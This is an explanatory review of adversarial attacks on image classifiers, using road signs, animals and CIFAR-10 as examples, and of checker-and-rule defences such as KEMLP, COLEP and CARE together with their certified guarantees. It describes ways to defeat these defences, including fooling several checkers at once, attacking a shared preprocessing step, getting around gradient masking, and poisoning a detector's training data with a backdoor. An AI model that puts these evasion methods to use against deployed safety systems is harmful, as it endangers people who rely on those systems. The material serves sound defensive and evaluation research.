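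When attacks are rare, an alarm is less likely to be genuine. *USAD* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%, which produces about 50 false alarms. If 1% of the inputs are attacks, there are ten to find, so at most one alarm in six is genuine. If 0.1% are attacks, about one alarm in 50 is genuine. Most cars will probably never encounter an attack, so all their alarms will be false.

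Much lower false alarm rates are possible in some settings. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) detects attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Three small models score each image for signs of an attack. If their average score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier has to confirm the alarm. Raising the threshold would also remove false alarms, but it would miss every attack that scores below the new threshold. The classifier can reject a normal image with a high score and still catch an attack with a lower one.

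In the main test, the detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. At 20 images a second, that would be about 19 false alarms an hour. However, the test used ImageNet photographs, and the detector had learned from attacks of the same general type and size. The attacks also targeted only the classifier and were not designed to evade the detector.

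## What happens when the attacker targets the checkers too?

Most attacks tested so far did not target the checkers. An attacker who knows about the checkers can search for a change to the input that defeats the whole system, and rarely has to fool every model to do so. It may be enough to make one checker unsure, pick a wrong label that few rules exclude, or disrupt a processing step that all the checkers depend on. Researchers have attacked many other image defences with full knowledge of how they worked, and few withstood the attacks.

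### Fooling a checker or silencing it

The most direct attack fools the main model and the checker with a single change, which is easier if the two have similar backbones. Against KEMLP, the attacker often doesn't need to fool every checker. In the earlier example of a stickered stop sign, the permissive octagon detector's +3 outweighed the main model's −2. If the attacker also gets the permissive detector to miss the octagon, the +3 disappears. The preventive detector still finds the octagon, but that adds nothing to the score, so the total is −2 and the system gives the wrong answer.

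The way Gürel and colleagues train their checkers probably makes this easier, because a permissive detector tends to output "no" when uncertain and a preventive one tends to output "yes". Neither output influences the final decision, so an attacker who makes the checkers uncertain leaves that decision to the main model.

An attacker can also target only the checkers, so that the system overrules the main model's correct answer. This is harder in the same example. The main model recognises the stop sign and contributes +2. If only the permissive detector fails, the score is still +2. If only the preventive detector fails, its −3 cancels the permissive detector's +3, and the score is again +2. The score falls to −1 only if both fail, and the preventive detector has to give the answer it was trained to avoid. But the main model alone would have withstood this attack. Adding checkers gives the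 attacker more networks to target, which matters most when the main model is robust and the checkers aren't.

### How little it takes when checkers output probabilities

In the system that Kang and colleagues built, a checker passes on its probability, so an attacker can gain something without changing the checker's decision. Write p for the main model's probability of "stop sign", o for the octagon detector's probability of "octagon", and w for the weight of the rule that a stop sign is an octagon. Adding up the four possible worlds gives

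corrected probability = p(1 + o(e^w − 1)) / [ p(1 + o(e^w − 1)) + (1 − p)e^w ]

For the altered speed-limit sign with p = 0.9 and o = 0, a weight of 3 cut the wrong answer to 0.31. The wrong answer wins again when the corrected probability passes one half, which happens when

o > ( e^w(1 − p)/p − 1 ) / ( e^w − 1 )

With p = 0.9 and w = 3, the threshold is about 0.065. The system will still output "stop sign" even when the octagon detector assigns a 93% probability to there being no octagon.

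Giving the rule a larger weight helps only a little. If the rule is unbreakable, a stop sign has to be an octagon, so the wrong answer scores 0.9 × o, where o is the octagon detector's output. The right answer scores 0.1 whatever o is, because a sign that isn't a stop sign can have any shape. The wrong answer therefore scores higher when o is above 1/9, or about 0.11.

The attacker also influences p, and a more confident main model lowers the threshold further:

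| Main model's probability for the wrong label | Octagon output needed, w = 3 | Octagon output needed, unbreakable rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | none | 0.010 |

In the last row, where w = 3, the wrong label wins even if the detector isn't attacked. The same happens at 0.9 with Kang and colleagues' own weight of 1.5.

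The same threshold makes it hard to overrule a correct answer. If the main model correctly labels a stop sign with probability 0.9, the attacker has to push the octagon detector's output from near 1 to below 0.065 to make the system reject the label.

A KEMLP checker passes on only "yes" or "no". If its cut-off is 0.5, moving its output from 0 to 0.065 has no effect, and the attacker has to push it past 0.5. This takes less extra effort than it might seem, because a network computes a raw score and then converts it to a probability. With the usual conversion, going from 0.001 to 0.065 takes about 60% of the change in raw score needed to reach 0.5. Still, an attacker who can only make KEMLP's checkers less sure, without changing their answers, gains nothing.

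### Finding the weakest point

An attacker who accepts any wrong label can choose the one that is easiest to reach. But suppose the attacker specifically wants KEMLP to read a stop sign as a speed limit of 50, with the same weights as before. The permissive octagon detector supports "stop sign", and the preventive border detector for the speed limit votes against "50" because it finds no round border. Suppressing one detector's vote isn't enough, because the other's still keeps "stop sign" ahead.

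Turning a 50 into a 120 is easier, because only the digit reader distinguishes the two. If the main model outputs "120" and the digit reader outputs nothing, the system answers "120". The other 17 checkers can't catch this mistake. A second digit reader with a different design might help, but more border detectors wouldn't.

An attacker can also target a step that the checkers share, such as GrabCut in KEMLP. If GrabCut selects the wrong region, the permissive detectors will probably find nothing and cast no vote, while the preventive border detectors will vote against every label. If those votes have equal weights, they lower the scores of all 12 labels by the same amount, and the main model's answer stands. The attacker would therefore have to fool only two components, the main model and GrabCut, instead of 19.

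An attacker could also corrupt the training data before the system goes into use. If the attacker can add images of stop signs with a small mark, labeled "no octagon", the detector may learn to miss octagons whenever the mark is present. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this hidden fault, called a backdoor, because the test images don't contain the mark. KEMLP's weights don't help either. They depend on how often each checker's votes are right in training, so a detector that works well on nearly all images gets nearly its full weight. If all the models learn from the same photographs, one attack can affect several of them at once. Collecting the checkers' data separately would limit the damage.

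### Many conditions within one budget

The defenders' main argument is that each extra checker adds a condition, and the attacker has to meet all of them with one small change to one image. The formula above supports this. Suppose three checkers each look for a different necessary feature of a stop sign, and all three rules are unbreakable. The wrong answer's score is then 0.9 times the product of the three outputs. If the attacker moves all three equally, each has to reach about 0.48, compared with 0.11 for a single checker.

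How much larger the change has to be depends on how the changes that fool each model relate. If they are all the same size and at right angles, fooling k models takes √k times the change needed for one, which is twice as much for four models and 4.4 times for 19. If the same change fools every model, adding models doesn't increase the change needed. If the changes conflict, so that hiding the octagon from one model makes it clearer to another, there may be no change within the budget that fools them all.

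The argument is strongest when the attacker's changes can't reach what the checker looks at, as with stickers and a border detector, provided the cut-out step still works. It is weak against pixel noise, which covers the whole image and reaches every model. It is also weak when the budget is far larger than the attacker needs, because the attacker can then meet several extra conditions.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested the argument on three combined defences. The first, feature squeezing, runs the same classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if the outputs differ. The second combines a general classifier with specialist classifiers, each limited to a subset of the labels. The third uses three separately published attack detectors and flags an image if any of them does.

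The table gives the average change needed to fool the classifier and get past the defence. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in colour values, which range from 0 to 1. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

| Combined defence | Images | Classifier alone | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
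| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists and a general classifier | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The defences made the attacker work harder, but the changes stayed small. For comparison, changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 amounts to 1.74 on this scale, almost ten times the change that got past the three detectors.

Of the three, the specialists are most like the checkers in KEMLP. Their designers assumed that an attacker couldn't fool all the specialists and the general classifier at the same time. He et al. did so for every image they tried. All the relevant classifiers agreed on the wrong label, so the system gave the attacked images its highest possible confidence.

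Much of feature squeezing's protection came from one component. Reducing MNIST images to black and white raised the change needed to fool the system to 3.86, and adding the smoothed version raised it by another 23%. On CIFAR-10, the attack on the combination found smaller changes than the attack on colour reduction alone (0.60 compared with 0.95). The combination is unlikely to be easier to fool than colour reduction alone, so the attack on colour reduction probably missed the smallest changes that would work.

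Fooling all three detectors was only slightly harder than fooling the strongest one, because attacks made against one detector often worked against the others. The first detector was a network that examined the image, the second was a network that examined the classifier's inner layers, and the third was a statistical test on the classifier's last hidden layer. Attacks made to get past only the first network also got past the second in 43% of cases and past the statistical test in 96%. Attacks on the statistical test transferred less well, getting past the two networks in 21% and 18% of cases.

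*ATHENA* (2020) argues for using many weak defences. It trains each classifier on images transformed in a different way and combines the outputs, for instance by majority vote. Which transformations work depends on the type of attack, so two or three can't cover every type, but a large and varied set can. This argument is good when attackers use standard methods, but weaker when an attacker designs the attack around the vote, because that attack doesn't have to be one of the types the defence was built for.

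None of these combinations used checkers like an octagon detector, which has its own task and a logical link to the main label, so the results don't prove that such checkers would fail. But they show that a designer has to test whether several models are hard to fool at once, rather than assume it.

### The record of informed attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors proposed in seven papers. They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its weights, and attackers who knew everything about it. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a real difference only on simple images.

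Detectors that used a second neural network did worst. One caught 98% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored it, but every attack succeeded once the attacker took it into account, and the average change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Carlini and Wagner find this unsurprising, since an attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two.

The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose label kept changing. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly strong defence. But they worked out that their search had been following a badly chosen measure of progress, and with a better one, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to change images about five times as much as it would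 have without the detector, though people still couldn't see the change.

Keeping a detector's weights secret may not help much. Against this same detector, Carlini and Wagner prepared attacks on one copy of the network and tried them on another, trained on different MNIST images. The attacks worked 90% of the time, and 98% when the change to the image was 15% larger.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests in which the attacker knew about the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen of these defences from leading conferences, including one that trained the members of an ensemble to be diverse. They got past all thirteen and found that most added no robustness. The original tests had often reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

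They found that complicated defences often depended on one or two parts, and that attacking only those parts was simpler and more effective than attacking everything. In KEMLP, the digit reader and GrabCut would be likely targets. Many detectors also failed against images altered so that the network's inner layers responded as they would to a genuine image of something else. A checker built on the main model's backbone would be exposed to this attack because it reads the same inner layers. A checker with its own network would at least force the attacker to imitate the genuine image's responses in both networks at once.

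Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining adversarial training with many other defences gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. This is a concern for KEMLP, whose best results came from such a combination. However, they attribute the loss to training against a weak attack, which teaches a model little. That explanation doesn't apply to KEMLP, because Gürel and colleagues trained the main model against attacks on the main model.

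There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them, but the evaluations it cites date from 2017 to 2020. It says that no current defence for systems that handle both images and text satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. It names adversarial training as one of the few methods that survive adaptive tests.

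Newer experiments on groups of models give mixed results. In the 2025 comparison of ensembles, an attack designed for ensembles badly weakened one group and barely affected another. The 2026 consistency check still detected an adaptive attack with an AUC of 0.95. That is better than most of the 2017 detectors achieved, but the check's designers created the attack themselves, and many defences looked good when only their designers had attacked them.

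### Why missing gradients mislead testers

Most tests of robustness follow gradients, so gradient masking can make a weak defence look strong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can mask its gradients:

- a step such as rounding has no gradient, or a misleading one;
- the defence makes random choices, so the gradient differs from one run to the next;
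- the computation is so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at one conference in 2018, all presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks lowered the accuracy of six of these to 9% or less and that of the seventh to 55%. One of the other two defences was standard adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to about 8/255 per pixel value.

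An attacker can get around a defence step that has no gradient in several ways. One is to run the defence normally but replace that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but they are usually good enough over many small updates. The attacker can also query the system without using gradients, prepare the attack on a substitute model, or target a different part of the system.

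A tester has the same options as an attacker but a harder job. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A tester therefore learns little from one failed gradient attack.

The choice of attack method also affects how strong a defence looks. Rounding colour values removes the gradient, so He and colleagues tried two workarounds. One was to run the search on a network without the rounding step and keep the images that still worked after rounding. With this method, black-and-white MNIST images needed an average change of 3.86. The other was to build a smooth approximation of rounding into the search. This attack also succeeded on every image, but the average change was 7.49. A tester who tried only the second method would have judged the defence almost twice as strong.

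Athalye and colleagues list signs that masking has affected a test. These include black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, single-step attacks that beat attacks with many steps, and random changes that succeed where the gradient attack failed. The attack's success rate should also rise with the size of the change allowed and reach 100% when there is no limit, since the attacker could then replace the whole image. Several of these checks require only the system's answers, so testers could apply them to a pipeline that has no gradients.

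Although KEMLP as a whole has no usable gradient, all 18 checkers are neural networks that do have gradients. A tester could replace only the steps that block gradients, such as GrabCut and the yes-or-no votes, with smooth approximations and compute gradients through everything else as it is. This would imitate the pipeline better than the distilled copy did.

Kang and colleagues attacked their complete system, including its reasoning component, which consists of sums and products and so doesn't block gradients. They limited the total change to 0.25 on the scale that He and colleagues used. On road signs, CIFAR-10 and animal photographs, the system's set of plausible labels still contained the right one more often than their 90% target. But the limit was small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.25 alters each colour value by little more than 1/255. The system also allows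 for attacks of this size by adding labels to the set, so the right label may be in it without being the system's first choice.

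## What can be guaranteed when every model is attacked at once?

A failed attack proves very little about a system's robustness, because a better attack may exist. Certified robustness instead relies on a mathematical proof that no change to the input within the perturbation budget alters the answer. Several systems that combine checkers with logical rules come with such proofs, and some of the proofs hold even if the attacker knows every model and targets all of them together. However, the proofs cover only small changes, and it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the rules.

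### Randomized smoothing

The usual way to get a proof for a large network is randomized smoothing, in the form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them, and outputs the most common label.

If an attacker changes the image slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly too. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the label counts can't change by more than a certain amount, whatever the network does inside. The most common label therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

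R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where p₁ is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label and p₂ is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The size of a change is again the square root of the summed squared differences in colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and the other 10% "speed limit". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the network labelled 99% of the copies "stop sign", the radius would be 1.16.

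The system can't run the network on every possible noisy copy, so it takes a sample and calculates a lower limit for p₁ that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If this limit is not above one half, the system abstains. Even if all 10,000 copies in a sample get the same label, the limit is only 99.93%, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. Certifying a radius of 2.0 with 10,000 samples therefore requires σ above 0.6.

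Noise this strong makes images hard to recognise. When Zhang and colleagues ran tests on animal images for CARE, an ordinary smoothed network correctly classified 84.0% of unattacked images at a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.25. It classified 59.6% correctly at σ = 1, which equals the full range from black to white.

A certified radius also covers less than it may seem to. A change of 2.0 alters each value by about 1.3/255 if it is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and is barely enough to turn a single black pixel white if it is concentrated there. Covering 1% of a white image with black stickers is a change of about 39. So these proofs don't cover the sticker attack on stop signs, where a border detector has its clearest advantage.

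### Bounding the models, then the reasoning

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, divided the proof for a system with checkers into two steps. (A later version has the title *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*.)

1. Smooth every model separately, by averaging its output probability over noisy copies of the image. If a model's average output is p, a change of size C can only move it within the range from Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a share.
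2. Find the combination of outputs within these ranges that pushes the reasoning component furthest towards a wrong answer.

If even the worst combination leaves the answer unchanged, no change of size C to the image can alter it. This holds even when an attacker targets all the models at once, because each model's output stays within its range whatever the attacker targets.

Suppose the main model gives a speed-limit sign a 0.1 probability of being a stop sign, and the octagon detector gives it a 0.05 probability of being an octagon. A change of 1.5σ can raise these probabilities to at most 0.59 and 0.44, so the main model alone could give the wrong answer. Adding the rule that a stop sign is an octagon, with a weight of 3, keeps the corrected probability of "stop sign" at or below 0.40, and the system still rejects the label. The rule extends the guaranteed radius from 1.28σ to about 1.67σ.

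For a real stop sign, the same rule weakens the guarantee. If the main model gives "stop sign" 0.9 and the detector gives "octagon" 0.95, the main model alone is safe up to 1.28σ, but the combined system is safe only up to about 1.08σ. A preventive checker can't add evidence for a stop sign, so attacking the checker can only help the attacker. A permissive rule would have the opposite effect on each of the two signs.

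Both calculations assume that one change to the image can push every model to its own worst case. But the worst change for one model may conflict with the worst change for another, so the true radius could be larger.

### Why the second step is hard

With one rule, the worst combination of outputs is easy to find because the corrected probability always rises when either output rises. When many rules are connected, raising one output can help or hurt the attacker, depending on the other outputs.

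Yang and colleagues proved that checking the robustness of a reasoning component is, in general, at least as hard as calculating its output, which is already #P-hard for a Markov logic network. Their proof turns a robustness checker into a calculator:

1. Let Z₁ be the total score of all the worlds in which the answer is "yes" and Z₀ the total for "no". The probability of "yes" is Z₁/(Z₀ + Z₁), and the difficulty lies in adding up so many worlds.
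2. Multiply the score of every "yes" world by an adjustable factor e^β. The probability becomes e^β·Z₁/(Z₀ + e^β·Z₁), which follows an S-shaped curve as β increases.
3. Ask the robustness checker how much the probability can move when β changes slightly, and repeat this for different values of β. The curve is steepest where the probability is one half, which happens at β = ln(Z₀/Z₁).
4. That value of β gives the ratio of Z₀ to Z₁, and so the probability that was hard to calculate.

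A robustness checker that was fast for every set of rules could therefore also do the sums quickly, and nobody knows a fast way to do them.

Even if a system can compute the sums, finding the worst case remains difficult. The corrected probability is a fraction, the score of the worlds that contain the label divided by the score of all worlds. Yang and colleagues bound the top and bottom separately, as if the attacker could choose different outputs for each, and add a term that depends on the difference between the two choices. Every setting of this term gives a valid bound, so their algorithm tries many settings and keeps the tightest bound, which may still be looser than necessary. For one simpler kind of reasoning component, a Bayesian network shaped like a binary tree, they found an efficient method that gives the exact worst case.

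### Primates and stock prices

The image test used 18 primate species from ImageNet and seven groups, such as "great ape" and "monkey". Each species and each group had its own network, making 25 in total. The rules covered membership (a gorilla is a great ape) and exclusion (a monkey is not a lemur).

Yang and colleagues let the attacker target a random 10% to 50% of the networks and assumed the others gave their normal outputs. The table shows the percentage of yes-or-no answers proven to stay correct, with σ = 0.25.

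| Share of networks attacked | Change of 0.25, with rules | Change of 0.25, single network | Change of 0.5, with rules | Change of 0.5, single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0 | 53.1 | 76.2 | 20.2 |
| 20% | 76.1 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 20.2 |
| 30% | 72.2 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 20.1 |
| 50% | 60.3 | 52.4 | 34.2 | 20.0 |

The rules helped in every row, but the results depend heavily on the assumption about the other networks. All 25 networks look at the same photograph, so a change made to fool one of them reaches the other 24, and the proof doesn't guarantee that their outputs stay normal. The single network's results hardly vary with the share of networks attacked, which suggests that it was under attack in every case, while at least half of the other system's networks were not.

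The advantage also shrinks quickly as more networks are attacked. For a change of 0.25, it falls from 32 points when a tenth of the networks are attacked to 8 points when half are. Yang and colleagues report no result for an attack on all 25. They explain that when many networks are wrong in a consistent way, the rules start to favour the wrong answer. The rules also don't help distinguish a gorilla from a chimpanzee or an orangutan once the gorilla network fails, since all three are great apes.

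Proving that an answer can't change doesn't prove that it is right. With a tenth of the networks under attack and a change of 0.25, the system with rules gave a provably stable answer in 95.0% of cases, but a stable and correct one in only 85.0%. For the single network, the two percentages were equal. So the rules made more answers stable, including some wrong ones.

In the second test, every model was attacked. Three language models read 4,810 news articles about nine companies and extracted share prices, percentage changes, and whether a price had gone up or down. The rules required these facts to agree. For example, if a share closed at $50 one day and $55 the next, the article should report a rise of about 10%.

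| Reduction in each model's confidence | Provably correct with rules | Provably correct without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 94.7% |
| 0.9 | 58.8% | 38.4% |

In these attacks, Yang and colleagues directly lowered each model's confidence in its top answer, without altering any text or changing the model's confidence in the other answers. The test therefore covers only the second step of the proof. It doesn't show how many words an attacker would have to change to lower a confidence score by 0.5, or whether the same edit could raise a consistent set of false prices.

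The figures without rules also look inconsistent. The model's accuracy before any attack was 91.3%, yet 99.7% of its answers were provably correct under the mildest attack. These figures can't both be right if they use the same examples and the same definition of a correct answer.

### Smoothing the whole system at once

Randomized smoothing works for any classifier, so CARE avoids the two-step calculation by treating the entire system as one classifier. It adds noise to the photograph, runs all the models and the reasoning component on that noisy copy, and records the final label. After repeating this for 10,000 noisy copies, it counts the labels and applies the radius formula to the counts.

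The proof applies to the whole system as it actually runs and doesn't refer to the individual models. If the radius is 2.0, no input change smaller than that can alter the final label, whether it fools one model, all of them, or the reasoning component. The graph network only approximates the logical rules, and its errors can make the answer wrong, but they don't weaken the proof.

This guarantee takes a lot of computation. The animal system has a main model for 50 species and 113 detectors, 85 for attributes such as "furry" and 28 for groups such as "big cat". If each of these 114 models has its own network, certifying one photograph takes 1.14 million network runs.

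Zhang and colleagues tried to certify 500 photographs, ten of each species, using the 1,590 rules. The table gives the percentage that each method classified correctly and certified at the given radius, with σ = 1.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 59.6 | 40.8 | 22.8 |
| Ensemble of six networks | 62.2 | 41.8 | 26.8 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 57.2 | 45.4 | 34.0 |
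| Smoothing with training for consistent answers | 54.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| One network with extra outputs for the other tasks | 51.6 | 45.0 | 34.0 |
| CARE | 87.0 | 78.2 | 61.8 |

At radius 2.0, CARE certifies 61.8% of the photographs, against 36.0% for the best alternative. The CARE row takes the best of three versions at each radius, but they differ by less than three points at 2.0. CARE's lead is almost as large, at 25 points, at radius 0, where there is no attack. Its main strength is therefore that it recognises animals through heavy noise much better than the other methods, and this gives it a larger certified radius.

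On road signs, the same approach gained almost nothing. At a radius of 0.4, CARE certified 84.4% of 486 images and the best alternative certified 83.3%, a difference of about five images. CARE's lead never exceeded 1.4 points at any radius tested. One likely reason is that the road-sign system has less information for checking the main model. It has 20 extra detectors and fewer than four attribute rules for each sign, compared with about 31 rules for each animal. The pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so noise that hides a sign's main features probably hides its border and symbols too.

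A third test used small pictures of five-letter words, with one model for the whole word and others for the letters. It gives an idea of how far the proofs fall short of what attacks can do. The noise level was σ = 0.5 and the allowed change was 1.2:

- An attack on the word model alone left CARE with an accuracy of 63.2%.
- An attack on the word and letter models together left its three versions with 43.0% to 46.2%.
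- The proofs guarantee 15.0% to 18.0%.

The true accuracy against the best possible attack lies between the last two results. Attacking every model together clearly lowered accuracy more, so the first figure was far too high.

### Extra labels or logic?

Unlike an ordinary network, CARE consists of several networks, learns from attribute labels, and combines their outputs with a graph network that uses the rules. The results don't separate the effects of these differences well.

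More detectors helped. With ten randomly chosen detectors, the version of CARE with the simplest main model certified 29.2% of the animal photographs at radius 2.0. It certified 40.8% with 30 detectors, 57.8% with 70, and 61.0% with all 113. At this radius, three of the five methods in the table did better than 29.2%, although Zhang and colleagues write that ten detectors are enough to beat the other methods.

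Adding more networks for the same task had little effect. Increasing an ensemble from 3 to 30 networks, with σ = 0.5, raised the share of inputs certified at radius 1.0 from 46.4% to only 48.2%. This supports the idea that checkers should have different tasks.

The attribute labels may work for a reason that has little to do with what the attributes mean. The dataset assigns them to species, not to individual photographs, so a fox counts as having a tail even if the picture shows only its face. An attribute detector therefore detects a group of species. Each species has its own pattern of 85 "yes" and "no" answers, and the closest pattern may still identify the animal when a few answers are wrong, as in an error-correcting code. Arbitrary groups of species might work nearly as well as meaningful ones, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

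The CARE paper tries to measure the value of reasoning by replacing the graph network with a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted outputs. With the same detectors, the linear classifier certified between 34.0% and 36.4% of the photographs at radius 2.0, compared with 61.8% for CARE. At first sight, reasoning accounts for about 25 percentage points.

The comparison has two problems. One version of the linear classifier has exactly the same results as the network with extra outputs, on all 27 non-zero accuracy figures across the three noise levels. Different systems would hardly ever match so closely, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. With σ = 1, the linear classifiers were also less accurate at radius 0 than the main models whose answers they received. Repeating those answers would have given better accuracy, so the classifiers seem to have been poorly trained.

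Even a correct version of this test wouldn't isolate the effect of the rules. The graph network has hidden layers and is also trained on the true labels, so it can learn useful combinations of attributes without the rules. A better test would give it shuffled rules, or compare it with an ordinary network of the same size.

The other datasets differ in how much of CARE's gain comes from the extra labels alone. In the test on malicious PDF files, an attacker may change a limited number of each file's 3,514 features. CARE's headline result for seven changes is 54.5%, compared with 22.6% for an ensemble. But one network with extra outputs reached 53.8%, so nearly all of that gain came from the extra labels. With five or six changes, CARE's lead over this network was between four and five points. On the five-letter words, CARE certified 73.6% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 11.8% for the network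 with extra outputs, so the labels alone were not enough. The letters determine the word, which gives an advantage to a system that reads them separately and knows the spelling.

### A guarantee for a set of labels

COLEP, a system by Kang and colleagues, uses a method called conformal prediction. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set is designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time.

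In its basic form, conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Set aside, for example, 1,000 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Give each image a score that is high when the model assigned its true label a low probability.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 901st as the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

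If the new image comes from the same source as the 1,000 images used to set the threshold, its true label has at least a 90% chance of being in the set. This holds even for a bad model, though such a model will need large sets. An attack breaks the guarantee because attacked images no longer resemble those 1,000 images.

COLEP restores the guarantee by planning for the worst case. Smoothing gives a range for each model's output, and a formula converts these into a range for the corrected probability. The system can compute this range directly because each of COLEP's rules connects a label to an attribute in one direction, so the worst case puts every output at one end of its range. When setting the threshold, the system uses the worst score that an attacker could cause for each image, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger. Alternatively, the system can keep its ordinary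 threshold and calculate how far below 90% an attack could push its success rate.

As written, though, COLEP doesn't quite provide the 90% guarantee. It sets each label's threshold using all the images, including those without that label. With 50 equally common animals, 98% of the images aren't pandas, so the threshold for "panda" can meet the 90% target even if it leaves "panda" out of the set for every real panda. Setting each label's threshold using only images with that label would fix this.

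In practice, the sets contained the right label often enough. Kang and colleagues compared COLEP with an earlier method that applies smoothing and conformal prediction to a single model. The attack was AutoAttack, limited to a change of 0.25.

| Images | Single model: right label in the set | Single model: average set size | COLEP: right label in the set | COLEP: average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
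| Road signs | 96.8% | 2.36 | 97.0% | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 3.56 | 92.3% | 2.55 |
| Animals | 92.3% | 5.98 | 95.2% | 4.57 |

COLEP's sets were smaller and contained the right label slightly more often. As with CARE, the improvement was smallest on road signs. Kang and colleagues also calculated how low an attack could push the success rate at the ordinary threshold. COLEP's guaranteed rate was higher than the single model's on all three datasets, and the gap was widest at a change of 0.5. On the road signs, colour rules helped more than shape rules because the networks detected colours more accurately.

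A set of two possible signs is hard for a car to use unless it can act on the more cautious one. The 90% is also an average over images, so it need not hold for each image. An attacker who can choose which sign to alter would choose one the system is likely to get wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

### What robust detection would imply

Tramèr's theorem applies even if a designer only wants to detect attacks reliably. A detector that withstands every change up to ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2, by searching around a rejected image for a version that the detector accepts.

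The search makes the classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine settings, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ versions to try. Following gradients might find an accepted version quickly, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network.

The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects an image whenever anything within ε/2 of it would get a different label. If an attacker moves an image by up to ε and the detector accepts the result, the point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of both. All three must then have the same label, so the accepted label is correct.

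A certified classifier can carry out this test efficiently by rejecting every image it fails to certify. For example, CARE certifies 61.8% of the animal photographs at a radius of 2.0, so with this rule it would be a detector guaranteed against changes of up to 4.0 on the same 61.8%. However, it would reject or misclassify the other 38.2% even without an attack, which is far too many for a practical detector.

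Published proofs closely match this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% against attacks of size 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector from another group reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The option to reject images roughly doubled the attack size that the proof could cover and had little other effect.

Many detectors without proofs appear to do much better, and the theorem makes those results easier to judge. Tramèr subtracts the false alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the error rate on clean images from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, tested on changes of up to 4.0, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. If that held against every possible attack, it would imply a classifier with 56% robust accuracy for changes of up to 2.0, where the best known one had about 10%. The same detector's test on handwritten digits allowed changes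 of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker could have replaced a 3 with an 8, so the attack used in the test was evidently far from the strongest possible.

VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful attacks on CLIP with almost no false alarms. If it did as well against every attack within the tested size, CLIP's robust accuracy at half that size would nearly equal its clean accuracy, which no known ImageNet classifier achieves. More likely, attacks designed to evade the detector would get past it more often.

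Such a result is possible, but Tramèr argues that data limits robustness more than computing time does, and if so, the result is doubtful. Adversarial training, for example, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and fails only on new ones. The comparison assumes that the detector and the best classifiers learned from similar data. A system with checkers has a legitimate advantage here, because the checkers use attribute labels and rules that an ordinary classifier never had. In CARE's animal results, such information accompanied a large gain in certified accuracy.

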